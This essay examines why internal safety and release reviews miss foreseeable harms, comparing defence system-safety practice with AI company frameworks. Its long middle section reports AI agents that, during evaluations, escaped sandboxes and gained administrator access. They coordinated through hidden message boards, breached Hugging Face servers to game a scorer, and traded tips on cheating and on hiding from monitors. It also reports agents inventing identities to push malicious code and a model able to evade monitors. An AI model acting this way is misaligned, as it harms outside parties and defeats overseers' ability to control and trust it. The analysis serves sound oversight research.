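# How internal safety and release reviews miss foreseeable harms in defence programmes and AI companies

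## What safety and release reviews do, and what makes a harm foreseeable

In a safety review, an organisation examines whether a system or activity could cause harm before allowing it to go ahead. Armed forces and their contractors hold these reviews before they test or field a weapon, and space agencies hold them before a flight. AI companies hold release reviews for the same purpose before they make a model or feature available to users. These reviews stop many bad ideas, though it is hard to say how many because a prevented accident leaves little trace. They also let through some serious harms that could have been predicted by people inside the organisation or from published science.

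### A review in a defence or aerospace programme

The work starts from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, such as a fuel leak beside a hot pipe. American defence programmes follow *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. It dates from 2012, and the department last changed it in September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association divide the process into eight steps. The programme writes down its approach to safety, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, chooses measures against them, carries out those measures, verifies that they worked, has someone accept the remaining risk, and manages that risk for the life of the system.

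Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four categories, from catastrophic to negligible. Probability has five levels, from frequent to improbable, plus a sixth for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A matrix combines the two ratings into a single risk level: high, serious, medium or low. In the matrix on the NDIA slides, a catastrophic hazard of remote probability counts as serious. If the engineers lower their probability estimate one level, to improbable, the same hazard counts as medium.

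That one row matters because the risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but only the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept a serious risk, and only the service's most senior acquisition official can accept a high one. The standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, also requires a representative of the future users to concur formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Since March 2007, officials have had to accept a risk before the programme exposes any people or equipment to the hazard, so the rule covers tests as well as fielding. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on these rules, treats a test or demonstration as a separate acceptance decision.

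The evidence comes mostly from the people building the system, including the contractor's engineers and the programme's own safety staff. The programme manager must eliminate hazards where possible and manage the risk where not, and is also responsible for cost and schedule. Some programmes, especially British ones, gather the evidence into a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Critics say that writing the argument can crowd out the search for hazards. Shortly before a flight or major test, there is usually a readiness meeting where each group reports that its part is ready and discloses any unresolved issues, and a senior official gives or withholds final approval.

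On paper, the process continues once the system is in use. Mishap reports and users' experience may reveal a new hazard or show that engineers had rated an old one too low. Someone with the right authority then has to accept the revised risk.

### A release review in an AI company

Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and the safeguards each capability requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these frameworks share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include a timetable for tests, an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, conditions for halting development, and some internal and external oversight. METR adds that the policies otherwise differ.

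OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough for a reader to trace how evidence leads to a decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The framework tracks three fields: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented route to such harm and needs safeguards during development as well. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.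 The company handles smaller harms through other policies and tests.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, they may add slower work with outside experts. If the model reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.

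The committee only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and may decide without the committee. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Other testers try to provoke bad behaviour by writing prompts meant to get round the model's refusals (jailbreaks) or by hiding hostile instructions in web pages that the model will read. The company reports the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

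The review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed this course. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so staff built a new set from 20 recent ones. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

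OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concludes that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September with monitors that can halt a task, and at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

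OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed this against better results on other alignment tests and released the model.

Most of the evidence was OpenAI's own, though its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also credits outside testers, including Irregular on cybersecurity and SecureBio on biology. Within three weeks of release, the company clarified the card's account of its alignment tests and corrected health-benchmark figures that came from a misconfigured test. In November, it brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

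OpenAI does not present any of this as a finished safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats such cases as a goal and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A defence programme also needs the formal agreement of a users' representative before anyone accepts a serious risk, but OpenAI's framework gives no one that role.

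### Six links

An organisation can follow all of these steps properly and still cause a disaster, as Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026). A review prevents a particular harm only if six things are true.

1. The activity comes under review. OpenAI's framework covers a new or changed deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold which no existing Safeguards Report deals with. Somebody has to make that judgement before the review proper begins.
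2. The harm is in scope. A defence programme rates only the hazards on its list. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three fields that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks.
3. The reviewers estimate the size of the harm well, both how bad it would be and how likely.
4. The tests can show it. OpenAI itself treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it.
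5. The finding reaches the person who decides, in a form that person can use.
6. That person acts on it, by stopping, delaying or changing the plan.

Suppose each of the six links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all six hold is then 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the review misses nearly half of the harms it might have prevented, even though each stage is fairly reliable. Making one link perfect raises the figure only to 59%. For the whole chain to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 98.3% of the time.

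The 0.9 is illustrative, and the assumption that the links are independent is false. If each link on its own holds 90% of the time, the whole chain could hold anywhere from 40% of the time, if no two links ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Without independence, multiplying gives the right answer only if each 0.9 is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones have held.

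In practice, the steps of a review tend to fail together because they share causes. The most common cause is probably programme pressure, the push from schedule, budget, rivals or sponsors to go ahead. The same deadline can narrow the review's scope, shorten the tests and make the person in charge reluctant to stop.

Suppose four programmes in five are calm, with each link holding 98% of the time, and the fifth is hurried, with each link holding 58% of the time. The average for any one link is still 90%. The chain now holds about 72% of the time overall, up from 53%, but that average combines 89% in the calm programmes with less than 4% in the hurried one. An organisation that judged its reviews by their average record would therefore learn very little about the hurried programme, which most needed a review.

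Under these procedures, a mistake at the third or fourth link can also remove the people who might have caught it at the fifth or sixth. In the defence matrix, if an engineer understates a catastrophic hazard by rating it improbable instead of remote, the decision drops to the programme manager and the users' representative no longer has to agree. At OpenAI, if the automated test results stay below their thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, and then nobody has to examine the safeguards for that capability.

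### What counts as foreseeable

A harm is foreseeable if a competent person could have predicted it from knowledge held in the organisation or published at the time, whether or not anyone did. It is enough that they could have named the kind of harm and how it could happen, without knowing when it would happen or who would be hurt. An unlikely harm can still be foreseeable, such as an explosion with a one-in-fifty chance of happening.

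Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on what was known when the decision was made. When manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, no chemist knew that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism in 1974, and from then on the harm was foreseeable to any manufacturer who followed the science. Anyone judging a past decision has to work from what was on record beforehand, because people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

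A use can be foreseeable even if it is forbidden. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that carmakers have to allow for failures caused by "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even when the contract rules that abuse out. The essay applies the same reasoning to chatbot developers, who have to plan for what users will do even if the terms of service ban misuse. For example, users hold very long conversations, which can weaken a model's safety training.

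The modern study of this subject starts with the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. Merton allowed that unanticipated effects may be welcome, so his argument was more careful than the claim Barkett and colleagues take from it, that purposive action inevitably produces consequences that run against its aims. His list of causes is more useful here. People fail to anticipate consequences because they lack knowledge, because they make mistakes, such as assuming that what worked before will work again, or because they want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else the action will do. In the last case, the knowledge they need may already be available to them.

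"They should have seen it coming" can therefore describe quite different situations, and four are worth keeping apart.

Sometimes nobody knew of the harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons before 1974. Such a harm was not foreseeable, and no review at the time could have caught it by consulting existing knowledge. More research, a smaller trial or closer monitoring afterwards might have caught it.

In other cases, someone knew about the problem but was never asked, or had no channel for reporting it. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. Barkett and colleagues conclude that the relevant information existed but never reached those with the authority and knowledge to act on it. Better tests would not help much with this kind of failure.

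An organisation may also consider a harm and judge it small. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased the authority of a piece of flight-control software and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. The software caused two airliner crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Finally, the organisation may know of the risk and accept it. The signature at the end of the defence process exists for this purpose. OpenAI recently accepted a risk when it released Astra despite its reduced monitorability. Accepting a risk is not in itself a failure, since every aircraft flies with some remaining risk. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on the size of the risk, what the organisation gained by taking it, and whether the people exposed to it had any say.

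The last two are easily confused. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued that freezing weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA launched anyway and seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision at length, found that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, after years in which flights had come back with damaged seals and no disaster (she called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance). On her account they had judged the danger small, though the decision looks like a risk knowingly accepted. If she is right, harsher penalties for reckless managers would not have saved the crew, because the managers did not think they were being reckless.

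In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner used the reports of official accident inquiries to study how organisations fail to use knowledge they already have. He called these cases "failures of foresight". In his account, a disaster has an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events accumulate that don't fit the organisation's beliefs about danger. People misread these events or attend to a better-understood problem instead. Each department has only part of the information, and nothing forces anyone to combine it until the accident happens. Managers also dismiss complaints from outsiders, on the assumption that outsiders don't understand the work.

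One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. A local engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger in 1963. The board's engineers knew a lot about accidents underground, but the board had no policy for its tips.

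## Testing that no release review covered: the AI incidents of 2026

A release review can keep a dangerous model from the public, but a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. Before release, AI companies train their models for months, test them for dangerous abilities and use them in their own research. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No release review covered that test, so the first of the six links failed and the other five could not apply.

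### Why no review stood in the way

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, only a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development. Staff find out which threshold a model has reached by testing it, so they have to start testing before they know whether it needs those safeguards.

One of those tests is ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps unaided) receives flawed software and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. If it succeeds, it can retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this on 21 July, in its first public statement about the attack.

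METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The research model would never have faced a release review, however strict. Sol ran without the commercial product's safeguards.

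That left the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as the main protection for everyone else. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended to keep agents on different tasks apart, but the agents shared one internal server that supplied them with software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it had balanced security against usefulness when choosing its controls, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Someone had therefore assessed risk when deciding how to set up the network, but OpenAI describes no separate step at which anyone asked what this particular model might do in this particular test if the network limits failed.

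### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The dates below come from that technical report unless another source is named.

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get internet access. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

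Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as the moment when OpenAI knew, though it is more exact to say that one team knew. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It started adding a protocol for models that act against their developers' intentions only after the attack, with severity levels that determine when staff must escalate. As far as the published record shows, no rule in May required the team to escalate what it had seen.

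Training and testing continued for another month. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a security tool flagged scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

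By 27 June, incident responders had most of the important facts. They seem to have missed the administrator rights, which responders reported finding only in July. OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an agent scanning a network may have seemed to be doing its task. OpenAI also does not say who could have overruled the on-call staff, or what they would have needed to see before halting the run.

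Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server, which interrupted their work. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by early on 6 July. The same day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams have an established practice for reporting flaws to vendors, and OpenAI followed it within about a day, but it had no comparable practice for its other finding, that agents from separate runs had been working together.

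On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, and did not understand the significance of communication among the agents. On-call responders had seen the board eight days earlier, and one team had seen it in May. This could have happened without anyone hiding anything, and is a clear case of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Rebuilding the server wiped the board, but only as a side effect.

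OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It does not say in its report who approved the restart or why. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again, and by that evening the agents had a new message board.

METR reconstructed the following days from the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it started more batches on 10 and 11 July while the attack was developing. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the flags. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic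 scorer worked, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

No one at OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own, then announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this alert finally led the company to discover the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly the next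 day. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package server.

The first known command on a Hugging Face server came on 11 July, more than six weeks after the observation in May and two weeks after the advice not to stop. Whether the attack was foreseeable on 7 July depends on what the organisation can be said to have known. Particular people knew about the board, the forbidden internet access and the captured server. More of the evidence was in logs that OpenAI examined only afterwards. These showed, for instance, that agents in unrelated work had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI could also have found from its records that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total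 but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The general kind of harm was not hard to foresee by then, though nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face to study a scorer. Persistent agents with impossible tasks had already looked for help outside their sandbox and found it. A reviewer who had all of this evidence together on 7 July would have had good reason to delay the restart, but apparently no reviewer did.

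### OpenAI's explanation

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The company used the firmer "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account it published the same day.

Part of the explanation is that training had rewarded some of the models for solving tasks by improper means, which made the behaviour more common. The rest is how OpenAI supervised its own tests.

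OpenAI did not apply its product safeguards to these evaluations. The versions of its models that customers use have standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters against dangerous requests, and a second model that can check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

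OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, because the test could not measure the model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. Monitors that only watch would not have affected the result, and OpenAI has given no comparable reason for leaving them out.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate does not show what the monitors available in early July would have caught. A day's warning would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the people who received a warning on 27 June did not do so.

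The company also tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold, but that might not have been enough at this scale. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

OpenAI also concluded that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual definitions of a safety incident or a security incident. A security team would have seen the server captured in early July as the result of a software flaw, and would have blocked the flaw and rebuilt. An alignment researcher would more likely have asked why the agents were doing this and whether they would try again by another route. They tried again within two days of the rebuild. OpenAI now intends to specify which teams must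 take part in a response, which suggests that in July nobody was required to involve the alignment researchers.

OpenAI's list of remedies includes deciding who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, or approve a restart. This suggests that staff did not already know who had that authority, although OpenAI does not say so outright. In a defence programme, that authority would have been recorded in writing, because an official of the right rank would have had to accept the new hazard before tests resumed.

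That comparison can make the defence procedure look more effective than it is. The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, so they might well have rated the hazard as a software flaw they had fixed, and an official could have signed for it in good faith. The signature would have recorded who signed and why, which is more than OpenAI has published, but the leaders still would not have known about the message board.

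### What the published accounts leave out

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report includes almost none of the models' own words and none of its employees' reasoning. He also argued that the company treats the problem as more ordinary than it is. The missing employee reasoning matters most for 27 June and 7 July. Readers learn that staff advised against stopping and that the tests resumed, but not what anyone thought the risk was.

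Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR described some of these instructions. They told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length while working to get around it.

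OpenAI's response to the warnings was outside the scope of METR's report. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May and the alert of 19 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and praised the company for its openness, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the record of who knew what.

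OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that, with noted exceptions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

Critics thought the terms of METR's investigation were too narrow. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as arguing that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. That comparison seems too strong, given that METR received 1,300 unredacted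 agent records. It better fits the decision record, which METR had no mandate to examine.

Nolan's article also describes an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. For about two months, AI agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits in which they traded tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. Independent researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

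Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It has not said when it learned of the wiki, so it is unclear whether the wiki gave it another warning before July. If so, OpenAI had already seen agents cooperate without permission on a site it did not own, where rebuilding an internal server could not solve the problem.

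No American law required OpenAI to disclose either incident. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, noted that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

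On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next also published the story, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but conceded that it needed to move faster on security.

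The emails, as reported, gave a general warning about monitoring and did not mention a message board. But the warning described the weakness that OpenAI would identify in August, and it reached people with the power to act. If the newspaper's account is right, the executives who read the emails had the information they needed and decided to put the schedule first. Better reporting lines would not have changed that decision, though they would have helped with the message board, because the leaders running the July response lacked a piece of information.

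At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The three warned in a joint letter that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

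David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left too. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay in which he argued that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, after repairs to the one route responders had found, fits his description.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

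*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares OpenAI's case with four incidents at Anthropic and with a set of tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model practises hacking on targets set up for the purpose. The company had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed.

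The models had been falsely told that they were offline, which gave them some reason to treat every computer they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic's account also describes "biased reasoning", meaning reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", meaning persisting when harm is likely. On this view, the models had signs that the targets were real and continued anyway. An engineer can correct a false statement about the network before the next run, but that will not remove a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, so a review should check for both.

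Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave them internet access, so their actions online did not involve an escape. In 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, the agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised. These included inventing identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that only this refusal made the outcome harmless.

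These runs began four days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. By then, anyone in the field could have foreseen from published information that a model in a hacking test might attack outsiders. Still, OpenAI's first statement described agents breaking out of a closed environment, so a reader could have concluded that labs needed stronger sandboxes. Stronger sandboxes would not have helped the institute, because it had deliberately allowed access outside the test environment.

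### What each test took for granted

The published record covers what these agents did in much more detail than who approved the tests, but the test arrangements show what the people in charge were relying on. OpenAI relied on a barrier that it had tested and thought would hold. Anthropic's exercises depended on a barrier that was not there. The institute used no barrier and relied on the models to stay within their task.

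Each of these assumptions might have seemed reasonable beforehand, but too much depended on a single one. OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. OpenAI had removed the models' product safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain them, and it had no monitor reading their reasoning in case it didn't. A reviewer could have raised this without predicting any particular flaw, by asking what would protect outsiders if the sandbox failed.

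Companies discover that a model is dangerous by testing it, so putting every internal test through a slow process like a release review would delay that discovery. Researchers also run far more experiments than a committee could read about. A lighter rule might require approval only for important changes, such as using a more persistent model, switching off safeguards or connecting to the live internet. All three organisations would have needed approval under this rule. The restart on 7 July would also have needed it if the rule covered tests that followed a recent security breach.

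Rules are harder to write for work that nobody regards as hazardous. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments and invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory which found that, as early as March, agents given the everyday task of fetching public data had begun probing the providers' systems for weaknesses when the normal route failed. A rule limited to hacking tests would not have covered those agents, or the OpenAI agent that tried to break out on 8 May while filling in a spreadsheet.

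## Effects the review never asks about

Reviewers tend to ask questions they already know how to answer, such as whether a weapon will destroy its target or whether a chatbot's reply follows the rules. They can answer these questions correctly and still miss the main harm if it lies in the end-state effects, meaning what finally happens to people and the world after someone uses the system.

For decades, American war planners calculated the damage a nuclear weapon's blast would cause but left out the damage from fire. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote *Whole World on Fire* (2004) to explain why, and summarised her argument in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2005).

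### How planners came to leave out fire

A nuclear explosion over a city starts a huge number of fires at once. They merge and heat an enormous volume of air, which rises and pulls in air from the edges at hurricane force. Eden expects nobody inside such a mass fire, or firestorm, to survive. At Hiroshima, a bomb with the power of 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons) burned out 4.4 square miles within hours, so planners had evidence from the start that nuclear weapons burn cities.

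Eden traces the omission to the years before the Second World War, when American air planners set out to destroy specific installations with high explosives. Their bombers also burned cities during the war, but precision bombing remained the aim.

That aim determined what knowledge the government paid for. To knock down a particular building, planners need to know how much pressure it can withstand. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey studied the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its teams recorded the fires in detail but regarded them as a nuisance that made the blast damage harder to measure, according to the physicist Harold Brode, who later reread their reports. The experts who then worked out how to predict damage included outstanding civil engineers, such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois. They understood how structures respond to a load but had no comparable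 training in fire.

The nuclear tests of the following years produced more data of the same kind. John Lewis, who had planned several of the Defense Department's tests, described this in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), a letter to *Physics Today*. Engineers studied how heat ignites materials, but they kept those experiments separate from the ones on buildings so that neither would disturb the other. Most of the test structures were simplified models built to check a theory. Lewis wrote that the fire damage faded in importance as results from these bare structures replaced the records from Japan.

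Engineers turned the blast data into a set of damage tables known as the VNTK system. Each target had a code with a number for its hardness, a letter for the kind of blast pressure that destroyed it, and a factor for how much the duration of the pressure mattered. Planners combined the code with the weapon's power and accuracy to calculate the probability of destroying the target. The code had no entry for fire, so a planner could complete every step correctly without considering fire damage.

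By then, many specialists believed that fire was inherently unpredictable. Eden argues that this belief sustained itself. Years of government study had made blast predictable, and the lack of similar work on fire made fire look like a poor subject for study. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a government report reproduced by Atomic Archive, concluded that despite intense study there was still "no basis for estimating" the probability of a mass fire. But a 1990 guide for American targeting staff put the possible error in the predicted range of blast at up to 30% even in open ground, and Eden holds that the uncertainty for fire is no greater.

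Eden calls what the planners shared an organisational frame, an organisation's settled way of defining its problems and what counts as a solution. The frame determines what the organisation learns to measure. She adapted the idea from Wiebe Bijker, who had applied it to communities of engineers (Eden 2006, *Response to My Critics*). Once a frame is built into routines such as the damage tables, new staff absorb it by learning the routines, and nobody has to argue for it. Eden describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which an audience member asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that they were talking about counter-military operations, and carried on.

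Some people noticed the gap. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, complained that planners "used blast effect as the only criterion of damage", which he thought might lead to overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons. The government did not build up expertise on fire in response.

Leaving out fire was arguably cautious for the planners' purpose, since an officer who must be sure of destroying a command post is right to ignore damage he can't count on. But other officials used the same estimates to decide how many weapons the country needed and how many people a war would kill, and for those purposes the omission was incautious. In May 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the United States prepared an intelligence assessment to warn both governments what a nuclear exchange would do. It estimated 12 million deaths, counting only the effects of blast.

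Brode's team began work on predicting fire damage in the late 1970s with government money, and received more after the controversy over nuclear winter began in 1983. Scientists were also publishing openly on fire deaths, for example in the Institute of Medicine's *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or near Urban Areas* (1986). By the early 1990s, Brode's team and the war planners had calculated combined fire and blast damage for 50 sample targets and then for 300, and had shown how to fit fire into the existing tables. The government nearly adopted the method in early 1991 but shelved it by the end of the year. The Cold War was over, and senior officers were not convinced the change was necessary or feasible. In October 2004, the war plan still counted only blast.

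### How far fire reaches

Eden, the physicist Theodore Postol and Steven Starr describe what a single 800-kiloton warhead would do over midtown Manhattan, in an article that World Beyond War republished. On a clear day, it would start fires over about 100 square miles, a circle with a radius of about 5.6 miles.

| Distance from the explosion | Blast | Heat and fire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | Destroys houses and at least heavily damages high-rises | More than five times the heat at the edge of the Hiroshima fire |
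| 5.35 miles | Shatters windows and wrecks interior walls, but does little structural damage to heavy buildings | Twice the heat at the edge of the Hiroshima fire |
| 6 to 7 miles | Less than at 5.35 miles | About the heat at the edge of the Hiroshima fire, so the firestorm could reach this far |
| 9 miles | Breaks windows and many interior walls | First- and second-degree burns in the open |

A solid office block five miles from the detonation would probably stay standing after the blast and then burn. A planner who counted only blast damage would record the building as standing and the people inside as survivors.

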